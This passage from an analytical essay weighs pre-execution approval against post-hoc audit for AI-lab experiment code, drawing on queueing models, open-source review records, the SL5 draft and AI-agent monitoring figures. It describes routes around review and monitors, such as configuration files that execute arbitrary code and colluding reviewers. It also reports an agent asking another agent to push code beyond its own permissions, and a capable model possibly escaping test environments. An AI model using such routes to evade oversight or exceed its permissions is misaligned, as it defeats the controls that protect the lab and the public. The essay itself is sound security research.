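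AI agents have no salary or liberty to lose. A developer can delete or retrain a model, but the threat deters the model only if its training has given it a tendency to avoid those outcomes. None of the experiments described here tested for such a tendency. A laboratory could instead punish the researcher who launched the agent. She would then have a reason to restrict its access and monitor it, which may be the most that deterrence can achieve here. Researchers who promptly report an accident should be exempt, because they may be the first to notice it and would otherwise have a reason to hide it.

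### If the reviewer is an accomplice

Both rules assume that the second person wants to find harmful code. If that person is an accomplice, the detection rate falls to zero whether the review happens before or after the run.

Anti-corruption bodies commonly recommend the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people take part in a decision. Schikora wrote that Transparency International and the OECD had both recommended it, but that neither theory nor any evidence he could find supported it at the time.

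Laboratory experiments have since given mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany, and found that groups were more corrupt both when offering and when receiving bribes. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the bribers. It had no effect when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

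Participants in these games can profit together from a corrupt decision. A code reviewer usually gains nothing by approving sabotage, so the results don't show that ordinary review makes anyone more corrupt. The results are more relevant when an insider has offered the reviewer a share of the gains. They suggest that adding people to a decision is a poor safeguard if all of them can benefit from corruption.

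Colleagues who review each other's code every day may also start to exchange favours. In *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999), reciprocity was enough to establish bribery between two players, and harm to others had no apparent effect on it. At a laboratory, the favour might be as small as one quick approval in return for another. Neither researcher would intend harm, but a saboteur could exploit the habit.

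Recruiting an accomplice is risky for an ordinary insider. If a colleague reports the offer, the insider loses *L* before gaining anything, so the 20% threshold for approval applies here too. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, an insider should expect to lose by asking if more than one in five colleagues would report it. If the insider has to give away half of the gain, the limit falls to about one in nine. These figures are again illustrative, and an insider who knows a colleague well may be able to judge the risk much better. A thief who controls two stolen accounts can approve their own code without persuading anyone.

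A laboratory can make collusion harder by choosing the reviewer at random. If one of 20 qualified reviewers is an accomplice, that reviewer would receive the harmful code 5% of the time. But under pre-execution approval, an author who can see the reviewer's name might withdraw the code before anyone reads it, then submit it again. After 14 attempts, the chance of drawing the accomplice at least once would be about 51%. The system should hide the name until the review is complete, or keep the same reviewer when an author resubmits. Under post-hoc review, the code runs before the reviewer is drawn, so the author has to risk running it without knowing who will review it.

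Saved copies also let a second auditor check the first. If the laboratory re-examined a random 10% of its audited runs, with the same 30% detection and 90% identification rates, an insider and an auditor who colluded would face a 2.7% chance of discovery each time, which is far too low to deter a single large theft. If they did it 50 times, their chance of discovery would rise to about 75%, assuming the auditors' misses were independent. A second auditor can also check code that a reviewer approved before it ran, but only if the laboratory keeps copies of that code too.

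Before his experiment, Olken considered a similar problem, that a corrupt auditor might take a share of the stolen money. Missing spending fell anyway, in a country where he describes corruption as widespread. Monitors therefore don't have to be perfectly honest to be useful against many small thefts. To guard against one large theft by two colleagues, a laboratory needs limits that neither of them can change, such as a limit on outgoing data that another team controls.

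## What does each rule cost in waiting and reviewer time?

Both pre-execution approval and post-hoc review require someone to spend time reading the code. Pre-execution approval also makes the author wait for that review before running the code.

### How much reading is there?

At the invented laboratory, reading all 4,000 daily versions for ten minutes each takes about 667 hours under either rule, or eight hours a day for 83 people. If the 500 researchers shared the work equally, each would spend 80 minutes a day on other people's code. They could do some of it while their own jobs run, though most probably have other uses for that time.

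An auditor can save time by reading all of a researcher's code from one day together. The researcher's eight versions usually share most of their code, so the auditor can read the first one and then only the changes. If this takes 20 minutes per researcher, total reviewer time falls to about 167 hours. An approver can do the same only when the researcher submits several versions at once, which isn't possible if each version depends on the previous one's result.

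Auditing a random quarter of the versions separately would also take about 167 hours. With a 30% detection rate, this would catch a single harmful version 7.5% of the time. Reading whole days together is the better use of that time unless it makes auditors so much less careful that they detect 7.5% of harmful versions or fewer.

However, in 20 minutes an auditor can cover only about 67 lines at 200 lines an hour, the speed above which McIntosh and colleagues counted a review as hasty. That may be enough for a day of small adjustments to a familiar script, but a new script needs longer. The auditor also has to see the changes in order. If a harmful line appears in the third version and disappears from the fourth, someone who reads only the last version will miss it.

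### Waiting hurts short experiments most

Suppose a researcher runs eight experiments, each depending on the one before. If each experiment takes *w* hours to write and run, and each approval takes *a* hours, the series takes 8(*w* + *a*) hours. With one-hour experiments and two-hour approvals, that is 24 hours instead of 8, or three working days instead of one.

| Length of each experiment | Eight in a row, no approval | Eight in a row, two-hour wait before each | Increase |
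|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 17 hours 20 minutes | 1,200% |
| 1 hour | 8 hours | 24 hours | 200% |
| 1 day | 8 days | 8 days 16 hours | 8% |
| 1 week | 8 weeks | 8 weeks 16 hours | 1% |

The wait adds 16 hours in every row. A team planning a week-long training run would hardly notice it, while someone trying out ten-minute changes would lose most of two working days. These figures assume that a reviewer is always available. If nobody reviews at night, a long experiment that is ready at six in the evening can wait all night to start.

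The researcher can do other work while she waits for a review, so the laboratory doesn't lose all of the waiting time. How much it loses depends on whether she has something useful to do and how long she needs to get back into the experiment afterwards.

The delay also reduces reviewer time, but only because the laboratory does less research. If every researcher works through dependent experiments and waits two hours for each approval, each finishes about 2.7 versions a day instead of eight. Reviewers then read about 1,333 versions, which takes 222 hours instead of 667.

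### Why busy reviewers are slow

In the two-hour wait, the reviewer reads for only ten minutes, and the code spends the rest of the time in a queue. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes versions in the order they arrive. Versions arrive at random moments, and reading times vary randomly around an average. The average time from submission to approval is then

reading time ÷ (1 − utilisation),

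where utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time that they spend reading.

| Utilisation | Average time in the queue and review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes |
| 95% | 200 minutes |
| 99% | 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 90% doubles the average time, because a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after several versions arrive together. The two-hour wait corresponds to a utilisation of about 92%.

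Keeping reviewers busy all day therefore means long waits for everyone else. If utilisation were 50% instead of 92%, the eight one-hour experiments would take about 10 hours 40 minutes instead of 24 hours. But reviewers would have to be available for a total of about 1,333 hours a day instead of 727. They could do other work between reviews if they were willing to drop it when code arrived.

The single-reviewer model overestimates the wait at a large laboratory where anyone can review anything. If 91 full-time reviewers shared one queue and were each busy 92% of the time, the average version would wait less than a minute before someone started reading it, since one of them would nearly always be about to finish. A two-hour wait at such a laboratory would probably have other causes. Perhaps only two or three people understand each project, or the reviewers are researchers who check the queue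 between their own experiments. Teaching more people to review each project would then shorten the wait without adding reading, although reviewers who know a project less well may notice less.

### What happens when there is too much to read

The model no longer holds when more code arrives than reviewers can read. Suppose the laboratory's reviewers can review only 3,600 of the 4,000 daily versions.

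Under pre-execution approval, 400 versions a day can't start. The people who wrote them notice immediately and slow down, complain to a manager or look for a way around the rule. Under post-hoc review, all 4,000 versions run and 400 a day join the review backlog, which is easy to ignore because it doesn't stop anyone's work.

After 30 days, the backlog is 12,000 versions, or 3.3 days of auditing. If auditors take the oldest code first, a version that runs today will wait about 80 hours for its audit, which is past the 72-hour deadline. The laboratory would have begun missing that deadline on about day 27. The 12-hour response brings the total to 92 hours. The egress limit of 3.3 megabytes per second allowed for only 84 hours, so a thief would finish copying the weights before anyone stopped the job, even if the auditor recognised the theft.

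Auditors could instead read the newest code first. Most audits would then be prompt, but thousands of older versions would remain unaudited, perhaps permanently.

It would be better to audit 3,600 randomly chosen versions a day and openly leave the rest unaudited. Every audit would be on time, and no author could predict which code would go unaudited. But this would weaken deterrence slightly. With a 30% detection rate and a 90% identification rate, an insider's chance of being caught would fall from 27% to 24.3%, just below the 25% needed to deter the insider with a lot to lose from an irreversible theft.

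A laboratory that doesn't want to leave any code unaudited could limit how much unaudited code each researcher may have. A limit of 21 versions each would cap the backlog at 10,500, which auditors could clear in about 70 hours. A researcher who reached the limit would have to wait for an audit before running anything else. Overload would then slow research much as it does under approval, and managers would hear about it before the deadline passed.

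### A simulation of software teams

The research closest to a direct test of the two rules compares review before and after a commit. In *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017) built a discrete event simulation, a program that plays through a process one event at a time, such as a developer finishing a change or a reviewer picking it up. They modelled certain agile development processes, in which teams work in short cycles, and looked for performance differences large enough to matter in practice.

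In the simulation, the better order depended on the team's circumstances, and in many situations there was no practically relevant difference. The study condenses the main factors behind this result into rules of thumb. It treats the choice as easy where the nature of the process or team clearly favours one order, and uses the simulation for the cases on which people disagree.

Tobias B. (2016), one of the model's builders, wrote in *Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, a discussion on a question-and-answer site for programmers, that they had checked the model against real data only to a "very limited" degree and had no measured values for a large share of its inputs. Their main check was to show it to several practitioners. Two examined it in detail, one used to reviewing before commits and the other after. Tobias B. added that with better data they would probably have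 analysed the data instead of building a model. The paper, published a year later, reports validation from practitioners' feedback and, in part, from industry data.

Even a perfect model of commits would underestimate how much pre-execution approval delays a researcher. A developer waiting for permission to commit can normally run, test and keep improving the code on their own machine, but a researcher waiting for pre-execution approval can't. A finding of "no relevant difference" for software teams is therefore compatible with the threefold delay calculated above.

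### The Apache record

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) uses the public emails and commit histories of six large open-source projects, including the Apache web server from 1996 to 2005. Five of the six allowed review either before or after a change was committed, and the study has figures on both for four of them. Trusted developers could commit first and receive comments later, while other people had to post a change to a mailing list and wait for review.

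The researchers measured how long each review lasted, from the author's message or commit to the last reply. They also counted the issues reviewers raised, including questions and misunderstandings as well as real defects. Their statistical models adjusted for the size of the change, the number of reviewers, and the experience of authors and reviewers. The table converts their estimates into a comparison within each project.

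| Project | Length of review after a commit, compared with before | Issues raised after a commit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | 37% shorter | 26% fewer |
| Subversion | 49% shorter | 35% fewer |
| FreeBSD | 53% shorter | 37% fewer |
| KDE | 78% shorter | 23% fewer |

Review after a commit was faster in every project, but reviewers raised fewer issues. They may have looked less closely at code that was already committed. The developers may also have been better, since only trusted ones could commit before review, and the models may not have fully accounted for this. Reviews after a commit typically involved one reviewer, compared with two in most projects when review came first, but the models already account for that difference.

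Apache's formal rule for reviewing first required more than a check by one other person. A change needed at least three binding votes in favour and no veto, according to InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007). Rigby and colleagues also describe a "lazy" version, in which a core developer posted a change, set a time limit and treated silence as approval.

These records don't show whether anyone read a commit that drew no reply. Only 8% of Apache's commits drew one. Developers on these projects usually reply only when they have something to add, so the other 92% include commits that somebody read and found acceptable, and perhaps many that nobody opened. A laboratory therefore needs auditors to record each version they read, even when they have no comments.

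People ignored proposed changes too. About a quarter of the changes posted to Apache's list for review received no reply, as did about two-thirds on FreeBSD. But an ignored proposal stays out of the shared code, unlike an ignored commit, which is already in it. Similarly, code waiting in an approval queue has not yet run, unlike code in an audit backlog.

One Apache developer feared that committing first would turn into "commit-then-whatever" as the work piled up. Rigby and colleagues found some evidence against this. In Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD, months with more commits also had more commits that drew a reply, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. Depending on the project, half of the reviews after a commit began within two to four hours, and only 2% to 3% of issues came up after more than a week. By this measure, volunteers with no deadline were much faster than the invented laboratory's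 72 hours, although the figures cover only problems that somebody noticed.

Apache's developers made about 32,000 commits in almost ten years, or roughly nine a day, while the invented laboratory runs about 32,000 versions in eight days. Apache's reviews after commits also depended on very few people, because the most active reviewers took part in about 72% of them. Changes were typically a few dozen lines at most, and the projects insisted on keeping them small.

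The record mildly supports reviewing first as a way to catch ordinary defects, because reviewers raised more issues that way. It has no data on malicious defects. The researchers did not know how many defects the reviewers missed, let alone whether anyone had planted one. Commit-first projects also relied on trust within a small group, and a malicious insider would abuse that trust.

InfoQ observed that commercial teams generally preferred to review first because they would rather lose a change than let a bad one into the product. Developers used to reviewing afterward disliked the delay. On Subversion's mailing list, Stein (2005) advised against posting every change for review first because "It *really* slows down a project." This was one developer's opinion, but it fits the estimate that Subversion's reviews took about twice as long when they came first.

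### What happened when output tripled

Code now arrives much faster than it did at Apache. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a set of changes that an author submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. By April 2026, the average active developer produced 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

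The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people who reviewed code grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. In the simple queue model, doubling a reviewer's utilisation from 45% to 90% would raise the average wait from 18 minutes to 100.

The company avoided much of that wait by changing what review meant.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
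|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The amount of unreviewed code grew more than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. If the first column of the table holds for early 2025, the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

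Reviewers may have stopped reading carefully, but a silent approval can also follow a careful reading, and simpler changes need fewer comments. After adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Both results would be surprising if reviewers were simply approving AI-written code without careful reading.

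The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise either, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure misses many defects and incidents. It is almost useless for detecting sabotage, because nobody reverses a change they haven't found to be harmful. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other firms might see smaller increases in output.

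Some of the same researchers found a different trend in public code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents on GitHub had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. The paper contrasts this with work by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written code and commented less over time.

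Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's code also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. In 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. In about 22% of human-written ones, it was the developer who wrote the change. If these developers count as independent reviewers, agents' code gets more independent review, and otherwise it gets less. A laboratory that lets researchers approve their own agents' work could report high review coverage even if no second person had read the code.

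Some evidence, mostly from one company, suggests that review becomes thinner as volume rises, and some evidence points the other way. Neither study planted flaws to test what reviewers noticed. McIntosh and colleagues found that undiscussed changes had more defects, which is a reason to worry about silent approvals, but their finding predates AI agents writing code.

Research agents could produce far more code than this company's developers. The ten agents that Ning and colleagues tested ran about 435 trials a day in total. If 50 of the invented laboratory's 500 researchers each ran a group like that, the agents would add 21,750 versions a day to the 4,000 that people write. Reading the agents' versions for ten minutes each would take 3,625 hours, or the full working day of about 453 people. At that volume, people could not read every version under either rule and would have to choose which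 code to read or let software do most of the reading.

### Ways around a slow approval

In the best-documented workaround, managers at the company that He and colleagues studied introduced AI review and automatic approval for pull requests late in the study. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster. An approval rule can therefore formally remain in force while people read a shrinking share of the code.

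Authors can wait less often by bundling several changes into one submission. In *Thinking About Code Review*, Kent Beck describes a loop in which developers write more code while they wait for a review, so their next pull request is larger, takes longer to review and gives them still more time to write. He adds that the loop also runs in reverse, with faster reviews leading to smaller requests. This is a programmer's argument, not a measurement, but the open-source records support the part about larger changes taking longer to review. In the models by Rigby and colleagues, doubling a change from 17 to 34 lines added 1.8 hours to the review. The median pull request at the company with the AI target also grew, from 35 lines to 61, though AI tools may explain that better than waiting does.

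Bundling experiments can be sensible. A researcher could write one program that runs all eight and chooses each new setting from the last result by a fixed rule. With a single two-hour approval, the series would take about 10 hours instead of 24. The reviewer would have more to read but could see the whole plan. Bundling unrelated changes is more worrying, because a harmful line is easier to hide among 400 others, and a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs two hours to get through them.

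The remaining workarounds are inferences from how researchers and clusters operate, since no study cited here measured them in an AI laboratory.

A researcher could get one flexible program approved and then pass new code to it as configuration. For example, the approved script might read a formula for the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model) from a settings file and execute whatever it finds there. An honest researcher might add this feature to try new formulas without waiting. Anyone who can edit the file could then replace the formula with instructions to copy data, without changing the approved program's fingerprint. An interactive session creates a similar gap, because the reviewer approves it before seeing any of the commands the researcher will type.

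While one experiment runs, she could also write three possible next versions, submit them all for approval, and then use whichever fits the result. She would wait less, but reviewers would read three versions for every one she ran. If many people did this, reviewers would be busy more of the time and everyone would wait longer, which would give people a reason to submit even more versions in advance.

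As a last resort, people may run code outside the laboratory, such as on a personal computer or a rented cloud machine. This does little harm if they use public data, but if they take the laboratory's own code or data with them, a rule meant to protect that material has caused it to leave the laboratory.

Authors have much less reason to avoid post-hoc review, because they never have to wait for it. The pressure is on auditors instead, particularly if an overdue audit blocks a colleague's next job. An auditor with 40 versions due by six o'clock can meet the deadline by marking them all as read. A laboratory could look for this in its records by comparing the length of each version with the time its auditor spent on it. To look for workarounds under approval, it could check whether submissions are getting larger and how many different experiments each approved program runs.

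## How do standards and laboratories combine the two rules?

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most explicit published combination of the two rules. It requires code with direct access to protected weights to be tested and signed before it runs, but allows experiments without that access to run before anyone has fully reviewed them.

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

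Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They thank security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but note that those thanked do not necessarily endorse the contents. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is preliminary, and no laboratory has to follow it. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and adds them to an existing catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

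### Signed code inside, unreviewed code outside

Machines inside a weight enclave run only programs on an approved list. All code must first pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature. The AI chips check the signature themselves, so someone who has taken over the host computer still can't run unsigned code on them. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding environments, where a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types the next one.

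Outside the enclaves, the proposal is meant to support "rapid prototyping and experimentation". Code that has not passed full human review may run on confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. This is mainly intended for AI models that write and run their own research experiments. Outside these machines, a laboratory should again allow only approved software, although it may weigh security against speed.

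The draft allows some code to run unreviewed and does not require a later audit, so a laboratory that followed only the draft could run an experiment whose code nobody ever reviews. A later version might add an audit requirement, since Thiergart and colleagues expect laboratories to adopt many other controls as well.

They did plan for later checks on data from outside the laboratory. A laboratory must record which version of a detector screened each piece of data, so that it can screen the data again when detectors improve. It could similarly save copies of experimental code and have better automated reviewers reread them. Rereading the code would come too late to stop a theft, but it might expose an insider who still works at the laboratory.

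The rule for enclaves also leaves open whether anyone has read the code. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the key holder may not have read it. For the tests, the draft refers to a section whose added guidance covers hardware, such as checks for counterfeit parts. Thiergart and colleagues presumably expect a person to review enclave code, because they describe code outside enclaves as lacking "the full human review process". A laboratory that wants code approved before it runs should say that a second person must read each version before anyone signs it.

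### Access, merging and running

Laboratories have published more about who may open a file or change shared code than about who may run an experiment. Suppose a researcher gets permission to read a model's weights, then writes a script that reads them and runs it from her own folder. A second person approved her access, but nobody approved the script, and she doesn't have to submit it for review because she isn't adding it to the shared code.

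Anthropic said in an April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. The company had described such two-party control in May 2025, along with extra review for sensitive code repositories. OpenAI said in a 2024 account of its research infrastructure that it also requires more than one person to approve access to stored weights.

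Requiring approval before code is merged is also common. OpenAI said in the same account that more than one person must approve code before it enters the branch the company uses to deploy its infrastructure. SLSA, an open framework for securing the software supply chain, has a similar requirement at the highest level of its track for source code. Two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, which is a version of the code that can be changed only under set rules.

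| What the second person approves | What they can stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a file or system | Someone without a good reason opening it | An approved person runs harmful code |
| Merging into shared code | A harmful change reaching everyone who uses that code | Someone runs harmful code without merging it |
| Running an exact version | A harmful job starting | The reviewer misses the harm, or the job fetches new instructions later |

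Google's gate for its clusters and the enclave rule in the SL5 draft belong in the last row. Anthropic also lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices, which is useful against malware, but the risk report doesn't describe an equivalent control for research jobs on the cluster. In a closer example, Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments closed until someone had reviewed them manually.

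### Approval by software, with people checking a sample

Anthropic's rules for merging code seem to have loosened as AI wrote more of it. According to the April risk report, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, an undated article by Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, describes a system in which people concentrate on regulated or critical code. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If people had to review all of it, according to Clinton, the team could move only as fast as they could review.

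Anthropic now sorts its codebases by risk. Some require strict human approval for every change, while in others several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, can approve a change. The system logs the reasons for each automated approval, and people later check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. This combines the two rules and applies them to merging. Clinton doesn't give the size of the sample or a deadline for checking it. He also writes that engineers own final approval, so it isn't clear how often a person reads a low-risk change before it merges.

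Anthropic's own figures suggest the new system helps with ordinary bugs. The share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Neither figure measures how often the system detects sabotage. Anthropic could probably calculate that rate, because its security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes, but the article doesn't report the results.

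AI laboratories also check what their coding agents have done. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. OpenAI reported that an AI monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. The monitor escalated about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months. At Anthropic, software filtered out most of the alerts, and people then reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week.

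This is much faster than a 72-hour audit, but it covers AI agents, so a person who writes a harmful script by hand may never appear in these records. People also see very little of the activity directly, so those at the end of the process are unlikely to hear about anything the first monitor misses.

Anthropic's April report makes the same division as the timing condition. Anthropic judged that monitoring its agents after they act would probably find evidence of egregious behaviour for most of the risks it examined. But it called such monitoring unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo, and said it relied on blocking measures of varying effectiveness for those.

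An auditor also needs a complete list of what ran. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic had not yet achieved its goal of building central records. Until a laboratory has such records, it can set a deadline for auditing every experiment but can't be sure it has met that deadline.

### Is research code screened less consistently?

Carlucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical laboratory where AI-assisted review covers research code less consistently than infrastructure code. They constructed this generic example from public documents, then examined it with methods that engineers use to analyse hazards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

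The paper's source for this claim is Anthropic's April risk report, so the two count as a single piece of evidence about one company. Anthropic wrote that its automated reviewer is mainly relevant to infrastructure code, because research code is "less consistently merged" into the primary codebase. Experimental scripts that are never merged are therefore the most likely to escape review. Anthropic added that its reviewed codebases contain some of its research code and the large majority of the nontrivial code it uses directly in developing models.

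Carlucci and colleagues also suggest how good rules could weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Managers grant exceptions that nobody later withdraws. Engineers remove an alarm that has never caught anything. The amount of code grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision may be sensible, but they all reduce safety, because the people making them want faster work and fewer interruptions. This account comes from published documents, and the paper doesn't show that such weakening has happened at any laboratory.

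A recent decision at Anthropic shows how reasonable such a step can look. The company used to check a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the principles it wants its models to follow. According to the roadmap, Anthropic stopped these routine checks because they revealed nothing that other reviews had missed, and a recent repeat also found nothing. That may well have been the right decision for training data, but random audits of code are also meant to deter people. If the deterrence works, the audits will find nothing, and a manager who judges them by their findings will want to cancel them.

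### A combined design

A laboratory could combine the two rules by sorting jobs according to what they can access. The parts of the design below already exist, but no laboratory has published a test of the whole design.

| What the job can reach or change | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Its own project's files and a small quota of processors, with no outside connection | The system saves a copy and starts the job | A second person audits it within 72 hours |
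| Protected weights, other teams' methods or an outside address | A second person approves the exact version | Auditors recheck a random sample |
| Shared code, a large training run or a decision to release a model | A second person approves the promotion | The system records everything that depends on it |

The cluster should sort jobs by their actual permissions, since a malicious author would describe every job as harmless. It should also count what a job can ask other systems to do. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated faults and could only read logs, write documents and post messages, so its own permissions allowed it to do hardly any damage. After a model upgrade, it messaged another AI agent, which could write code, and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped the change.

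The 72-hour deadline is safe only for jobs in which the egress limit and the other restrictions prevent permanent damage for at least 84 hours. Other jobs need a shorter deadline or approval before the run.

When an audit is overdue, the cluster should not start unreviewed jobs for anyone on the author's team. The author can't make a busy auditor read faster, but ten teammates can share the work. If one researcher's code for a day takes 20 minutes to read, three days of code from all ten takes ten hours, or an hour each if they read one another's. They might rush, so someone outside the team should reread a random sample. The team could still run code that a second person had approved in advance.

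This suspension should be automatic. In published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to expand a model's use before a full audit, but no named role with authority to restrict it. They also warn that an organisation's procedures may delay a correct order to stop an AI system until the order is useless. A manager could still let a team continue for a day by giving a written reason, but that exception should expire automatically.

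A new AI model is another reason to suspend running code without prior review, because an environment that contained earlier agents may not contain a more capable one. Anthropic acknowledged in its April report that its test environments might sometimes have mistakes that would let an attacker as capable as Mythos Preview escape, and it was using the model to look for them. A laboratory could require approval for all code from a new model until engineers have tested the environment against that model.

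Random checks would cover both rules. A second auditor would reread some of the code that colleagues had approved, and the laboratory would occasionally plant harmless test changes. The laboratory should set the number of checks in advance and keep to it even in quiet months.

When a result is promoted, someone should read the code behind it, including any earlier versions that code builds on, and the cluster should run the code again from the saved copy on clean machines. The second run could expose a made-up result, but not a fault in the code, because the same fault would produce the same wrong answer. The approver should read the code before the author's explanation of it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that an explanation can lead even a careful reviewer to confirm what the author intended instead of checking what the code does. They didn't test this, but showing the explanation second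 takes almost no extra effort.

### What the design would cost

Suppose 5% of the invented laboratory's 4,000 daily versions need access to weights or something equally sensitive. Suppose also that researchers want to promote 3.8% of the rest, the share of trials that AI agents kept in the study by Ning and colleagues. Each approval takes 30 minutes because approvals matter more, and auditors spend 20 minutes per researcher reading everything else that researcher wrote that day.

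| Work | Amount per day | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for sensitive access | 200 versions | 100 |
| Audits within 72 hours | 500 researchers' code | 167 |
| Approval at promotion | 143 versions | 71 |
| Random second audits | 50 researchers' code | 17 |
| Total | | 355 |

Reading every version separately would take 667 hours. The combined design takes about half that, or 43 minutes a day for each researcher. Only 200 versions have to wait for review before they run. The 143 promotions also wait for review, but their authors already have the results and can continue experimenting.

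The time saved depends mainly on how much research needs protected weights. If the share were 20% instead of 5%, the total would be about 644 hours, nearly as much as reading everything. A laboratory therefore has a strong reason to find versions of its experiments that don't need the weights.

### A parameter search on a small model

A researcher wants to know which learning rate works best for a small model that she trains from scratch on public data. She plans 40 runs of half an hour each. The job can read her project's folder and use eight processors, but it cannot connect to anything outside, so the cluster saves a copy of the code and starts the job immediately. With one processor per run, she has all her results in two and a half hours.

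Approving each setting separately would take a reviewer 400 minutes. The auditor instead reads one script and a list of 40 numbers. This works only if the settings file accepts nothing but numbers within a fixed range.

If she wants to promote the winning learning rate by using it in a large training run, a second person reads the script, checks that it measured all 40 runs the same way and approves the result. The other 39 settings need no further attention.

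The laboratory accepts that a harmful script could run for up to 84 hours. It could waste about $1,300 of computing time on eight processors. It could also permanently leak the project's methods if the environment had an unknown flaw. For a routine search on public data, this risk seems reasonable because it saves every researcher a two-hour wait.

The answer would change if the small model were trained on a protected model's outputs. Thiergart and colleagues include such outputs among the assets to defend, because a rival could use them to train an imitation. A job that reads a large collection of them should need approval, even though the model it trains is small.

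### An interpretability experiment on protected weights

Another researcher wants to find out whether a new model represents internally that someone is testing it. She has to record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Recording them requires direct access to the weights, so the job should run in a weight enclave, and a second person must approve the exact code before it runs.

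She could fairly object that this makes her work almost impossible. Interpretability research is often exploratory. She looks at one part of the model, notices something odd and writes a few lines of code to examine it more closely. Thirty such steps of two minutes each take an hour in an interactive session. If each has to wait two hours for approval, they take 61 hours, and she will probably stop following up small oddities. The rule would protect the model from theft, but it would slow research that might show the model is dangerous.

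Copying the activations out to study them elsewhere doesn't help much. Suppose a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). One million tokens would produce 2 terabytes of activations, twice the size of the 1-terabyte model used in the earlier calculations. At 3.3 megabytes per second, copying them out would take a week. If the laboratory raised the cap so that a researcher could have them in a day, a thief could copy out the weights in half a day.

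A researcher could do most of her exploring on a less sensitive model if it behaves in the way she wants to study, though a weaker model may not. Thiergart and colleagues allow lower-risk models to run outside the enclaves, where she could try ideas without approval and discard those that fail. She would need approval only for the few she wanted to repeat on the protected model.

Engineers could also build her a measuring tool that reviewers would approve once. She could then choose the input text, the layer and the kind of summary without writing new code, and her 30 steps would take about three hours, including the two-hour wait. The tool must not let her extract the weights by combining permitted measurements, a danger that Thiergart and colleagues raise for AI chips. It also may not support the most original questions, because its designers may not have thought of them.

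For those questions, a second person could sit with her and approve each command before it runs. This counts as pre-execution approval and removes most of the waiting, but it occupies two people. The SL5 draft would not permit it, because it bans interactive coding in enclaves. That ban is easier to justify when the threat is a state that might recruit both people than when it is a single careless or dishonest employee. There is also no evidence on how well someone detects harm while approving a command every two minutes.

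The best compromise is probably to explore on a less sensitive model, use the measuring tool for most work on the protected one, and reserve supervised sessions for questions the tool can't answer. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether their stricter checks on what the chips execute are feasible for interpretability and other common workloads.

Two risks remain. The reviewer may approve harmful code, which would then run with direct access to the weights and only the egress limit to contain it. The laboratory also accepts that some useful safety research will take longer or never happen. The second risk is harder to see because nobody records the experiments that a researcher decided not to try.

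### A change to a shared training library

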